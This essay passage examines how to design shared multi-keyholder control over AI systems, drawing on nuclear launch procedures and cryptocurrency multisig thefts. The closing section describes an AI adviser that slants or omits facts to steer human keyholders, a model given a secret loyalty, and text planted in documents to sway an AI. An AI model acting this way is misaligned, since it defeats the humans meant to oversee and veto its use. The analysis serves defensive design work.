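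Of the 62 systems, 55 assume that every party follows the procedure and at most tries to learn from what it sees. Rival rulers might not follow it. In the multiplication example, Bob could report 7 instead of 6, making the answer 16, and nobody would notice, as with a false Shamir share. A keyholder who was supposed to have only a veto could then secretly distort the model's decisions. Some protocols detect this kind of cheating, but they are slower.

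Privacy for users can also weaken shared control. Ma and colleagues warn that hiding prompts makes it harder to monitor how people use a model. Keyholders who cannot read an order have no basis for refusing it, so a system for shared control should hide the weights but let the keyholders read the orders.

Even then, their servers would have to take part automatically, because no official could review billions of multiplications one by one. A keyholder would gain a dependable way to stop the model. If every party must take part, any of them could halt an operation midway by disconnecting a server, without having to send a signal to the machines running the rest of the model.

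That power lasts only while the others have no substitute. Narasimhan warns that someone who chooses the questions can often work out a hidden calculation from its decrypted answers, and demonstrates this on a simple linear model. A language model is far more complicated, but a party that had saved millions of its answers could train another model to imitate them and run that model alone.

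## What nuclear command shows about shared control

Nuclear-armed states have more experience than anyone else in dividing control over a dangerous technology. Most of that experience comes from governments restraining their own officers. In a few cases, allied governments or several leaders each had some control over the same weapons, and these cases are closer to what the proposals for AI would need.

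### A launch from a Minuteman centre

The US has 400 Minuteman III missiles in silos in Wyoming, Montana and North Dakota. The officers who would launch them work in pairs, on 24-hour shifts, in control centres 60 feet underground (Stars and Stripes, 2025). Before going in, each officer has to state that nobody is forcing them to enter (*Nuke Field Vigilance*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

A launch order would arrive as a coded message, and both officers have to agree that it is genuine. They compare a code in the message with the code on a sealed authenticator, a card that stays in an opaque wrapping until an order comes. The card is in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one of them.

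If the codes match, the crew enables the missile by entering another code. In *The myth of the big red button*, Wiese quotes an officer who compares this to cocking a pistol. The two officers then turn their launch keys at the same moment. At Delta One, a Cold War launch centre that is now a museum, the key switches were 12 feet apart so that one person could not reach both, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*. Wiese describes a newer procedure in which the crew must turn one key and three other switches at the same time, which takes four hands.

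This sends only one "launch vote", and a launch takes votes from two crews. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *The Finger on the Button*, therefore count four people turning keys in two places. A command aircraft can also supply the second vote. An Air Force officer told Wiese that one crew can never launch alone, but Lewis and Tertrais cite Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, as saying that in some circumstances one crew could launch up to 50 missiles.

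The voting system also limits what a crew can achieve by refusing. Each squadron of 50 missiles has five launch centres whose crews form a 2-of-5 group, so four of the five would have to refuse to block a launch. If one centre tries to cancel an authorized launch, others can override it. If every crew refused, the aircraft could launch the missiles by radio.

Invented figures can show how this balances the two dangers. Suppose each officer has a 10% chance of refusing a genuine order, whatever the others do. A crew then fails to vote 19% of the time, but four or more of the five crews fail together only about 0.6% of the time. Now suppose each officer has a 1% chance of being willing to join a launch that nobody ordered. The chance that at least two complete crews are willing is about one in ten million, and they would still need the codes. Real refusals would not be independent, since an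 order that seemed insane to one crew would probably seem insane to the others.

The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this balance the "always/never" dilemma. Nuclear weapons should always work when the legitimate authority orders their use, and never otherwise. Measures that serve one goal tend to undermine the other. A government that fears a surprise attack may let officers launch without an order from the capital, while a government that distrusts its officers will keep the codes to itself. Lewis and Tertrais report that from 1957 to 1968, American presidents allowed some commanders to use nuclear weapons if they had no time or no way to reach the president.

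### Locks on the weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon or its launching system. Without the code, the people who have the weapon cannot arm it. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. Many of those weapons were on allied bases, where a host government or an invading army might seize them.

The earliest locks on nuclear weapons were mechanical combination locks. One version had a combination of five numbers, which the military could divide between two people so that each knew the middle number and the two at one end. Either person then had only two numbers left to guess, a weakness that Shamir's method avoids. Later locks took codes of up to 12 digits and disabled the weapon after several wrong attempts.

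The armed forces resisted the locks for years, fearing that a fault or a missing code would make their weapons unusable in a war. Blair said that Strategic Air Command, which ran the Minuteman force, set the launch code at every centre to eight zeros for this reason, and that crews had to confirm the zeros as part of their checklist until 1977. The Air Force told a congressional committee that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman missile. That would be true whatever the code was, since no crew has ever enabled a Minuteman to attack anybody. If Blair was right, the officers the locks were meant to restrain had made them ineffective while leaving them in place.

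American missile submarines did not get a comparable device until about 1997. Before that, their crews could physically launch without a code from outside, and the safeguard was the number of people who had to cooperate. Britain still relied on the same safeguard in 2007, when its defence ministry said its submarines did not need such locks because so many people had to act together.

### The president needs nobody's agreement

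The president alone decides whether the US uses nuclear weapons, and none of these steps gives anyone else a say. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president does not need the agreement of military leaders or Congress, and neither can overrule the order.

The president would call the Pentagon, where an officer would read out a challenge code. The president would answer with a code from a card known as the "biscuit". This exchange confirms only the president's identity. Accounts differ on whether the defence secretary must also confirm that the order came from the president. Lewis and Tertrais describe both versions, and the secretary has no veto in either.

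The president's sole authority also began as a safeguard. Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* says that President Truman introduced it at the end of the Second World War to limit what his generals could do. A National Security Council paper put it in writing in 1948, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*. Dumbacher notes that later reforms, including the coded locks, aimed to prevent accidents and unauthorized launches. The two-person rule therefore makes officers more dependable in following the president's orders, but it does not restrain the president.

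Major Harold Hering, who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, asked about this gap in late 1973 while training at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California to join a Minuteman crew. He asked how he could know that an order to launch his missiles came from a sane president. That November, President Richard Nixon, deep in the Watergate scandal, told congressmen that he could pick up a telephone and 25 minutes later 70 million people would be dead.

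The Air Force took Hering off the course. At a hearing, it argued that a launch officer did not need to know whether an order was lawful. Hering replied that he did need to know, because he was a human being. The Air Force discharged him in 1975 for failing to show "acceptable qualities of leadership". A senior general later said that Hering had set his own conditions for obeying an order. Hering denied this. He said he had always been willing to turn his key, but wanted to know what checks there were on the president.

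The general's complaint, fair or not, fits the way the Air Force chooses its crews. Its Personnel Reliability Program screens everyone with access to nuclear weapons. Wiese explains that the program is meant to remove both people who might launch without an order and people who would be less likely to turn their keys when ordered. Such screening might have excluded Colonel Kim, who kept asking what the helicopters over Seoul were for.

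Officers have a duty to refuse illegal orders, but the Congressional Research Service expects that doubts about legality would lead to discussion and a modified order more often than to refusal. Lewis and Tertrais mention a submarine captain who said he would want confirmation and a reason before launching in peacetime. That would be a real check, but it would depend on who was in command.

The usual defence of sole authority is speed. A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the US, and one from a nearby submarine perhaps half that. Detection and launch take up some of this time, so the president might have less than ten minutes to decide. The argument is weaker when the US is considering striking first. Members of Congress introduced several bills in 2025 to restrict a first strike, though Dumbacher thought they were unlikely to progress. Lewis and Tertrais go further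 and suggest that every nuclear-armed state might adopt some form of group decision. They see little evidence that adversaries take a nuclear threat less seriously when carrying it out would require a group decision.

### Consent between allies

Britain tried to get a say over American nuclear weapons, first through a written promise and later through hardware.

In August 1943 Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt signed a secret agreement in Quebec that brought British scientists into the American atomic bomb project. Each country promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain's representative gave that consent at a meeting in Washington on 4 July 1945, twelve days before the first test, and the US bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. If Britain had refused, it could have protested but not stopped the US from using the bombs, because the US had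 built them and held all of them.

The promise did not last. In 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut other countries off from American nuclear secrets, when few of its members knew about the Quebec Agreement. Senior senators were furious when they learned in 1947 that a foreign government had a veto over the use of the bomb. Britain, which badly needed American economic aid, gave up the veto in January 1948 in return for limited technical information and a new arrangement on uranium supplies.

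Britain later obtained a looser understanding about American bombers on its soil. In an emergency the two governments would decide together whether to use the bases, but the decision would depend on the circumstances at the time. A president could therefore say that there was no time to decide jointly. *A matter of joint decision*, a history of these procedures, describes how the Murphy–Dean Agreement of June 1958 set out whom each government would consult before using American nuclear forces based in Britain, or British forces with American warheads. Later prime ministers and presidents renewed the agreement.

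Britain also got a physical key with the Thor missile, which could carry a nuclear warhead from eastern England to the western Soviet Union. Twigge and Scott (2000) trace the deployment to American approaches in 1956 and a March 1957 meeting in Bermuda, where both sides wanted to repair relations after the Suez crisis. According to the Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*, the Americans wanted their own servicemen to run the sites, an arrangement the British government could not justify at home. But the McMahon Act barred the US from handing over the warheads.

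The solution was to divide control of the missiles between the two governments, which deployed 60 of them from August 1958. Royal Air Force crews ran the missiles and American personnel looked after the warheads, according to Kirtland Air Force Base. A British officer's key started the launch sequence and an American officer's key armed the warhead. This was a 2-of-2 rule, so either government could prevent a launch.

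This was much stronger than the Quebec clause because each government had its own staff at the site, guarding the part that the other lacked. To fire alone, the US would have had to seize a British air base, and Britain would have had to take the warhead from its American guards and then find a way to arm it.

But the British key worked only on those 60 missiles. The US had bombers and other missiles elsewhere, and Britain had no key to any of them. If the two countries had disagreed about whether to attack the Soviet Union, Britain could have kept the Thors on the ground, but the war would have gone ahead without them.

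The US placed 30 Jupiter missiles in Italy and 15 in Turkey on similar terms. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy worried that someone might fire them without his approval if the Soviet Union attacked the bases. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told the American custodians to destroy the weapons or make them unusable if anyone tried. During the crisis, Washington relied more on having its own people beside the warheads than on the second key.

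Kennedy then ended the crisis partly by secretly promising Moscow, without consulting Turkey, that he would remove the Jupiter missiles based there. They were gone by the following April. Turkey could use its key to block a launch, but the key gave it no say in the missiles' removal.

### Committees and briefcases

Nearly every nuclear-armed state leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to one leader, as the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making* observes. Pakistan is the clearest exception on paper. A committee of politicians and military chiefs, chaired by the prime minister, would decide by consensus or, failing that, by majority vote. A former official said that the code for using a weapon is divided among three people. Lewis and Tertrais suspect that the military would decide in practice because it has a majority on the committee, although by their own count the committee has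 five civilians and five officers. Their suspicion is still reasonable, since Pakistan's army has repeatedly overthrown civilian governments and the military looks after the warheads.

Russia may have something closer to a set of shared keys. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, the country's top military officer, are each thought to have a Cheget. This is a briefcase of communications equipment for authorizing a nuclear strike. Official doctrine says that the president decides, and does not explain what the other two briefcases are for. Published accounts contradict one another:

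- Russian Life (2025) reports that both of the other terminals must confirm the president's order, which would be a 3-of-3 rule.
- Time reported in 1992 that the president's briefcase worked only together with the defence minister's, and that the third could replace either of them.
- Korda (2020), in *What do Putin’s constitutional changes mean for Russian nuclear launch authority?*, thinks it more likely that the other two briefcases pass the order on, because neither official has a legal role in the decision.
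- The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* says that the General Staff has the launch codes and could attack with or without political permission.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* concludes that it is unclear whether all three Russian officials must agree to a launch, though the system is designed to stop one person from ordering it. Lewis and Tertrais raise a further question about Dmitry Medvedev, who was president from 2008 to 2012 while Vladimir Putin, to all appearances the more powerful of the two, was prime minister. Outsiders do not know whether Medvedev could have used nuclear weapons without Putin's approval.

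### Moscow, August 1991

The Soviet Union had the same three briefcases when a group of senior officials tried to overthrow its president, Mikhail Gorbachev. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) translates testimony that the plotters' prosecutors later published.

Gorbachev was on holiday at Foros, in Crimea, and the officers with his briefcase were in a guesthouse about 100 metres away. At 16:32 on 18 August their telephones, television and link to Moscow went dead. Only a radio telephone to the local exchange still worked, and staff there told them it was a breakdown. Lieutenant Colonel Vladimir Kirillov, who was in charge of the watch, reported the failure to General Valentin Varennikov, one of the plotters, who had just arrived. Varennikov said that this was how it should be and that it would last 24 hours.

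In Moscow, Colonel Viktor Boldyrev commanded the unit that connected the president to the nuclear forces. His staff told him the next morning that a rockslide had cut the cable. By then he had heard on the radio that a committee had taken power, and he drew his own conclusion about the cause. The General Staff ordered the briefcase back to Moscow. The officers responsible for it left Foros by 14:00 on 19 August and flew out that evening on the president's plane, after erasing the equipment's memory. Gorbachev returned to Moscow on 22 August.

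Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister and one of the plotters, had a briefcase, as did Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff. Tsypkin says that Moiseyev also supported the coup, but the Los Angeles Times' *Several Experts Say Coup Raised Scary Questions on Nuclear Controls* (1991) carried a correction saying that this was not established. Much else about those days rests on weaker evidence than the officers' testimony, including two press accounts, Time's *Where Was the Black Box?*, from the following week, and The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?*, apparently from 1992.

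| Claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Gorbachev's briefcase was cut off from 16:32 on 18 August | Testimony from officers in both Foros and Moscow |
| The General Staff took the briefcase back on 19 August, with its memory erased | The prosecutors' account, based on officers' testimony |
| The plotters at Foros seized the briefcase and its codes | A member of the Russian delegation, at third hand in Time; the testimony contradicts it |
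| Moscow also switched off Yazov's and Moiseyev's briefcases | Tsypkin, apparently from a specialist's later book |
| The heads of the missile forces, navy and air force agreed to block orders from the plotters | "Well-informed sources", according to Tsypkin |
| Moiseyev changed the codes, making all three briefcases useless | Moiseyev, in an interview after the coup had failed |
| The General Staff could still have launched without the president | A senior Soviet defence official, and Blair; Boldyrev testified that the system could not work without the president's terminal |

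Moiseyev had an obvious reason to claim afterwards that he had kept the weapons from the plotters. The American senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev about this in person on 2 September and was not reassured, according to the National Security Archive (2021).

The last row of the table matters most for shared control. If Boldyrev was right, cutting one telephone line disabled the Soviet nuclear deterrent. If the official and Blair were right, the president's key was never necessary. Under Time's version of the rule, any two of the three briefcases would have been enough, and the plotters would have had two if Moiseyev was with them. By most accounts, senior officers, unsure who would win, kept the weapons away from the plotters. Vice President Gennady Yanaev, the coup's figurehead, seems never to have received a briefcase.

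Tsypkin concludes that the technical barriers worked but the politics failed. The KGB, the Soviet security service, ran the president's telephones and guarded his house, so it could cut him off without touching the nuclear equipment. Yeltsin later broke the KGB into several agencies. By 2004 the command system itself had hardly changed, but the services that guarded the president and ran his communications answered directly to Putin. This arrangement protects the president from a repeat of 1991, but also gives him more control over the communication lines that any other keyholder would depend on.

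### How far the comparison with AI holds

An American launch order selects one of a set of prepared plans. It reaches the crews as a message of about 150 characters, and everyone who handles it knows what approving it means. An order to an AI system can be open-ended, like the one to guard a harbour, and leave most of the choices to the machine.

Nuclear keyholders also almost never have to act. The only nuclear attacks took place on two days in 1945, before any of these systems existed. Sixty years without an unauthorized launch is good evidence that the "never" side of the design works, at least with the people who have operated it, but it doesn't show that the design would work with officials who receive twenty requests a day and stop reading them. Nuclear command is a closer comparison for rare and definite AI decisions, such as releasing a model's weights or putting an autonomous force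 into service. Governments would seldom have to make these decisions within ten minutes, so the case for leaving them to one person is weaker than it is for nuclear retaliation.

A lock that disables a nuclear weapon after a few wrong codes works because a thief can't copy the warhead and try again. Guards will also notice that a stolen warhead is missing. Someone who steals encrypted weights can make as many copies as they like and keep guessing, so all the protection has to come from the encryption.

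A lock can stop a country from using weapons on its territory if it cannot copy them, as Ukraine's case shows. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory, but Russia controlled the codes and the command system. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give the weapons up. A country hosting encrypted model weights in a data centre would be in the same position only if it had no other copy of the weights and could not train a similar model.

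Unlike a warhead, an AI system might also influence the people who decide whether to use it. It might draft an order, summarise the intelligence behind it and answer the keyholders' questions. The difference is one of degree, because a president with ten minutes to decide already depends on reports from satellites, radars and computers, and American warning systems produced several false alarms during the Cold War. Dumbacher considers false information the main danger of using AI in nuclear command. American policy, echoed in a 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, is that only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons. Neither this policy nor the statements after the Shenzhen meeting two years later require more than one human to take part in the decision.

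Nuclear command differs most from command of an AI army in having people between the leader and the weapon. Lewis and Tertrais distinguish the authority to order a launch, which the president has, from the ability to carry it out, which the crews have. An army of AI systems would give both to whoever commands it, so its keyholders would have to replace the crews, custodians and staff officers as well as any check on the leader. The crews may be a weaker check than the soldiers in Seoul, since the Air Force selects them partly for their willingness to obey. But during the coup attempt of August 1991, people who had no formal say over nuclear policy could still wait and see who won. A program that counts signatures would have carried out the plotters' order as soon as enough keyholders had signed it.

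### What designers could borrow

The history of Thor and the Quebec Agreement suggests that a government's key is worth most when it controls something its partner needs and cannot replace, and when the government's own people guard it. MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" proposes giving eight American allies shares of a decryption key. If only Americans ran the data centres running the decrypted model, the allies would be in the same position as Britain in 1945. If the allies stationed their own engineers there, with the means to shut the machines down, the arrangement would be closer to Thor. Even then, they could block the use of only that model, not of others the US had built, just as Britain's key gave it no control over American bombers.

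Designers also need to decide in advance what happens when a keyholder does not respond. Cutting a cable can paralyse the system if silence counts as refusal, and may be the first step in a coup if somebody else can take the missing keyholder's place. Separate communications for each keyholder would make both attacks harder, provided that no single agency ran them all.

France offers a model for this kind of separation. According to Lewis and Tertrais, one chain of command carries out the president's nuclear orders, and a second, made up mostly of gendarmes, checks that an order is genuine and that the forces carry it out exactly. For an AI system, one organisation could run the machines while another, with different staff and equipment, checked the approvals and recorded what the machines did. But the French inspector who oversees these controls reports to the president, so rivals sharing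 an AI system would need inspectors who did not all answer to one of them.

Governments sharing an AI system would also have to reveal more than nuclear states do, by letting each other inspect the rule for which keys are needed and the machinery that enforces it. A nuclear state can keep its launch rules vague, since an enemy who doesn't know them will find it harder to disable its forces. After more than thirty years, outsiders still disagree about whether a Russian launch takes three briefcases, two, one or none. But a keyholder who doesn't know whether the others can act without them can't tell whether their own key matters.

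## How keyholders are deceived, captured or coerced

Attackers have tested shared keys far more often in cryptocurrency than in nuclear command. Anyone who can produce valid signatures for a cryptocurrency wallet can spend its contents, usually irreversibly, so many companies require several keyholders to sign. The large thefts since 2022 show how attackers get around such rules, but not how often the rules fail, because nobody reports on the wallets that stay safe.

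### Keys that only look independent

Ronin is a blockchain built for an online game. Its "bridge" held customers' money while they used it on the game's network, and withdrawals needed five of nine keys. Ronin's *Back to Building* explains that Sky Mavis, the company behind the network, had four of the keys. In November 2021, when the network was overloaded, a separate organisation, Axie DAO, let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. In March 2022 attackers tricked a Sky Mavis employee, got into the company's systems and found that they could produce the five signatures needed.

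The attackers took 173,600 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and 25.5 million digital dollars, together worth more than $600 million. According to Ronin's *Community Alert*, Sky Mavis discovered the theft six days later because a customer could not withdraw 5,000 ether. The keyholders whose keys the attackers had not used could have raised the alarm earlier if the system had notified them of every large withdrawal.

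Sky Mavis raised the threshold from five keys to eight, as Bankless' *Analyzing the Ronin Bridge Hack* notes, and recruited more keyholders. The higher threshold made theft harder, but under an 8-of-9 rule any two keyholders can block a withdrawal, so Sky Mavis, with its four keys, gained a veto it had not had before.

Adding keyholders does not help if they all run the same software. Chainflip, a service for exchanging cryptocurrencies, had 150 keyholders and needed 100 of them to sign. It also replaced its key every three days, as White points out in *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise*. On 21 November 2026 a thief took about $12.6 million using valid signatures that the network had never requested. According to the company's explanation, summarised in Onchain Diary's *Chainflip*, the thief had registered as a prospective keyholder a day earlier, connected to the existing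 keyholders' machines, and used a flaw in a third-party networking library to run code on them and copy their key shares.

One flaw was enough because the machines shared it, and the three-day replacement was too slow to stop an attack that took about a day.

The best defence is to list everything each keyholder depends on, including employers, suppliers, software and old permissions, and to count two keyholders as one if a single failure would expose both. The list soon goes out of date, as Axie DAO's forgotten permission shows. Some dependencies are hard to avoid, since only a few companies make advanced chips and most software uses the same free libraries.

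### Signing something other than what the screen shows

*Bybit just suffered the biggest attack in crypto history* (McGrath, 2025) reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost almost $1.5 billion from an offline wallet on 21 February 2025. The wallet needed three signatures, and three authorized people gave them. Their screens showed a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets, but attackers had altered the outside supplier's web page that the signers used, and the data they signed gave away control of the wallet. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, says that the malicious code sent the money to the attackers' address and that the FBI blamed a North Korean group.

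Nobody had stolen the three signers' keys, but the signers were not fully independent because they all relied on the same web page to see what they were signing. The attackers could therefore deceive all three through that page.

A separate signing device with its own screen can show the order independently of the web page. This works only if the screen shows the order in a form a person can understand, not as a long string of digits. The device also has to be genuine. White's *At least $86 million stolen via tampered Ledger hardware wallets* reports that more than 300 customers lost money after buying signing devices that apparently came from one reseller in Southeast Asia. Researchers who opened some of them found an added chip and antenna that captured the owner's secret and sent it out over the mobile network. Keyholders can reduce the chance that one tampered shipment reaches all of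 them by buying their devices from different suppliers.

Attackers can also deceive keyholders without tampering with what their screens show. Drift, another cryptocurrency exchange, let any two of five "Security Council" members approve administrative changes. Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026) describes how people posing as a trading firm began meeting Drift's staff in autumn 2025. They attended conferences, helped fix small problems and deposited more than $1 million of their own money. Eventually they got two council members to unknowingly sign transactions that handed over control of the exchange. BlockSec, a security company, attributes the signatures to phishing or misleading requests.

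The signatures stayed valid indefinitely, so the attackers could wait. On 1 April 2026 they used the signatures to take about $285 million within minutes. Drift had no delay between approval and execution, so nobody had time to intervene. Drift attributed the attack to a group linked to the North Korean state.

Crowell & Moring recommend a delay of 24 to 72 hours for major changes, a threshold such as three of five, and independent checks on what signers have been told. A delay would have given Drift's other council members a chance to see the transfer of control and object to it. A navy defending a harbour can't wait 72 hours, but it could impose that delay on changes to the list of keyholders or to the program that counts signatures. Approvals should also expire, because otherwise an attacker can collect them months apart and use them together.

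### Approval without thought

The largest theft took place on 29 October 2026, when attackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, without needing anyone to sign anything by hand. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, says that the attackers probably used an engineer's laptop to reach an internal service from which they could submit withdrawals. The company had found no evidence that anyone had stolen its private keys.

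*How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) explains why the attackers who stole from Binance didn't need the keys. An exchange has to pay customers quickly, so some of its wallets sign payments around the clock with no person involved. The main wallet in the theft had made nearly 19 million outgoing transactions. The attackers submitted their own payments, and Binance's systems signed them. They also got that wallet to sign an instruction giving control of it to a program they had written, which then moved about $2.5 billion in a single transaction. Dividing the signing key among several machines would not have helped if every machine had signed whatever the internal service sent.

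Binance suspended withdrawals and promised to cover all losses. It said it had replaced 98% of the affected tokens by 31 October (EconoTimes, *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign*, 2026). It later rebuilt its systems and revoked the affected engineers' credentials (Cabral, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*, 2026). The FBI blamed North Korea (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*).

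| System | Rule on paper | What the attackers had to control | Loss | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, March 2022 | 5 of 9 | One company's systems | More than $600 million | Higher threshold, more keyholders |
| Bybit, February 2025 | Three signatures | One supplier's web page | Almost $1.5 billion | Bybit covered the loss |
| Drift, April 2026 | 2 of 5 | Two people's trust | About $285 million | Outside lawyers advised delays and a higher threshold |
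| Binance, October 2026 | Automatic signing in some wallets | One internal service | About $6.3 billion | New systems and credentials |
| Chainflip, November 2026 | 100 of 150 | One flaw in shared software | About $12.6 million | Chainflip said it had prevented a repeat |

Keyholders for a busy AI system would face the same pressure to automate as Binance. Categories and budgets like those in the harbour example would limit the damage, provided that people still reviewed any order that changed who was in control. Ronin adopted a similar rule after its theft, promising that a person would have to review the largest withdrawals.

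Keyholders also get used to signing. An organisation could test them with occasional false orders that they ought to refuse, much as airports insert pictures of weapons into the images that baggage screeners see. The program that counts signatures must then reject a test order even if every keyholder approves it. Keyholders may also learn to recognise the tests, and a conspirator might tell them that a real order is a test.

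### The ceremonies for the internet's root key

The keyholders of the internet's domain name system have avoided all of these disasters. The system translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and a chain of digital signatures lets computers check that the answers are genuine. The root key is at the top of that chain. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, stores it at two guarded sites, in California and Virginia, inside devices that can sign with the key but are built not to reveal it.

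Each site has seven keyholders, who are volunteers from the internet community and not ICANN employees. Each keyholder has a metal key to an on-site deposit box containing a smart card, and any three of the seven cards can activate the signing device. Seven other people hold cards for recovering the backups, which requires five of those cards.

About every three months, several keyholders and ICANN staff meet to sign the working keys for a coming period. They follow a script published by ICANN line by line while the public watches online. The computer they use has no hard disk, so malicious software cannot survive on it from one ceremony to the next. A representative of Verisign, which maintains the root of the system, reads out the fingerprint of the file to be signed as a series of ordinary words, and everyone compares these with the words on the screen. A check like this through a separate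 channel might have exposed the substitution at Bybit.

Two breakdowns in 2020 tested the arrangement. In February a safe in California would not open, so ICANN postponed the ceremony for a few days while a locksmith drilled the safe. In April the pandemic kept the keyholders from travelling. Several sent their box keys to ICANN's staff and watched by video link while the staff produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three. Both responses kept the internet working, and ICANN carried them out in public. But the second gave those keys to the organisation that already owned the building, the safes and the signing device.

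These keyholders are better placed to witness a signing than to veto it. Five of the seven must refuse to block a 3-of-7 group, and because either site can sign, five would have to refuse at each. ICANN could also have the deposit boxes drilled. The keyholders would probably find out, and the resulting scandal would deter an organisation that depends on public trust, but it would be much less of a deterrent to a government in the middle of a coup.

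The ceremony also suits a task that is nearly the same every time and that everyone knows about months ahead. Approving the release of an AI model's weights or a change to the list of keyholders could work similarly, but secret or urgent orders could not. For those orders, a military could still follow a script, record the session and let a court or legislature see the recording later, though too late to stop the order.

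### Bribery, threats and arrest

Keyholders may also know exactly what they are approving and do it for money. Neutron, a blockchain that its developers had largely stopped working on, let owners of its tokens vote on changes. White reports in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* that someone spent $20,200 on tokens, won a vote and took control of two applications containing $9.5 million. The attacker escaped with $1.8 million, and did not need to find a corrupt official to buy the votes.

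High pay can't make keyholders immune to bribes, because control of a country's AI systems would be worth more than any salary. A better deterrent is the risk that one of them will report the offer. If each keyholder had an independent 30% chance of reporting it, the chance of exposure would be 66% for someone who approached three keyholders and 83% for someone who approached five. But a careful conspirator would start with the people least likely to talk. A ruler could offer them promotion and a pardon, and might also control the office that receives the reports.

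Violence against people who own or manage cryptocurrency is a growing worry in France. In January 2025 kidnappers mutilated the hand of David Balland, a co-founder of the signing-device maker Ledger, while demanding a ransom. Miller (2026) reports in *Security Concerns Rise Following Attempted Break-in at Binance France CEO's Residence* that in February 2026 three masked people entered the home of the head of Binance France, who was out, and left with two telephones.

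A keyholder who can sign at home is the easiest to coerce. If the key works only at a guarded site, with other people present and after a delay, a kidnapper has to hold somebody for longer and get them past the guards. Keyholders could also have a duress code that appears to work but secretly raises the alarm. These measures are much weaker against a government that arrests its own keyholders, because it may control the guards and receive the alarm.

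Putting keyholders in different countries limits what one government can achieve by arresting them. Under a 3-of-5 rule, no country should have more than two keyholders within its reach, whatever their nationality. The government may still be able to threaten an arrested keyholder's colleagues or relatives elsewhere. Two arrests also leave only three people who can sign, so all three must agree.

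The rules for replacing a missing keyholder can make matters worse. If the government can quickly appoint a successor, it can arrest a keyholder who refuses to sign and appoint someone who will. If nobody can appoint successors quickly, arresting three of the five leaves too few keyholders to use the key. Where deadlock does less harm than misuse, successors could be required to wait several weeks before signing. The keyholders who are still free should keep the power to stop the system.

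### Emergency overrides

Long delays and high thresholds make people want a faster route for emergencies. Token owners normally vote on major changes to Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, but any nine of the 12 members of its Security Council can act immediately. On 21 April 2026 the council froze about 30,766 ether that a thief had taken from a project called KelpDAO. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* values the frozen ether at about $71 million.

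Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains that the council briefly changed one of the network's core programs so that it could impersonate the thief. It moved the stolen ether to an address from which only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance could release it, then restored the original program. Most users who replied were grateful, but one, Robby Greenfield, observed that the power was not limited to recovering stolen money, because the council could impersonate any address that used the same route. Others asked who could request an intervention and complained that the council had published no criteria.

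The thief's private key was valid throughout but gave no protection against nine council members. Similarly, if an AI system needs three of five keyholders to approve an order but two engineers can alter the counting program in an emergency, two people are enough in practice to command the system.

Drift shows the danger of having no override. A reasonable compromise is an emergency group that can pause the system but not give it new orders. The pause would end automatically unless a larger group extended it. Designers have to build this pause in advance, because a group that can rewrite the program can also rewrite the limits on its own power. A simple pause could have frozen the stolen ether but not moved it to safety.

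Even a power to pause can do a lot of damage. After the attack on Neutron, the operators of Cosmos Hub, a connected network, stopped it for all its users for about 24 hours. They also moved about 1.73 million of its tokens out of the attacker's wallet. If AI systems were running hospitals or air defences, a day's pause might do more harm than the order it was meant to stop.

### When an AI system explains the order

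The Bybit signers needed to know where some money was going. The keyholders of a powerful AI system might have to judge a military plan based on thousands of pages of intelligence, or a change to a model that no human fully understands. They would probably ask another AI system to explain it. People already delegate some financial decisions to AI. OECD's *Trust Wallet Launches AI Agent Kit for Autonomous Crypto Transactions* (2026) describes software that lets AI agents make transactions on more than 25 blockchains under rules the user sets.

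An AI adviser could influence keyholders without lying, by leaving out an awkward fact, describing a raid as routine or stressing how little time remained. If three of five keyholders relied on the same adviser, whoever controlled it could often get an order approved with genuine signatures. That person could also block a legitimate order by giving the three keyholders reasons to doubt it. Investigators would find no stolen keys or bribes, because the keyholders would have acted on advice that sounded reasonable.

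The company that trained or updates the adviser would have the most obvious opportunity to do this, particularly if it had given the model a secret loyalty. Somebody who wants an order approved could also try to manipulate the adviser by adding text to the documents it reads that is meant to sway an AI system and that a human would skip. A tool that many employees trust may also give an intruder access to many of them at once. In the Binance theft, the company says that its internal AI tools helped the attackers reach its wallet engineers' devices.

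The natural remedy is to use independent advisers. Under a 3-of-5 rule, no adviser should serve more than two keyholders, so that a captured adviser could deliver at most two of the three approvals needed. This requires at least three advisers. Each keyholder's own staff should run that keyholder's adviser on the staff's own computers, and the adviser should not be a copy of the system that drafted the order. When advisers disagree, the keyholders at least know to ask why.

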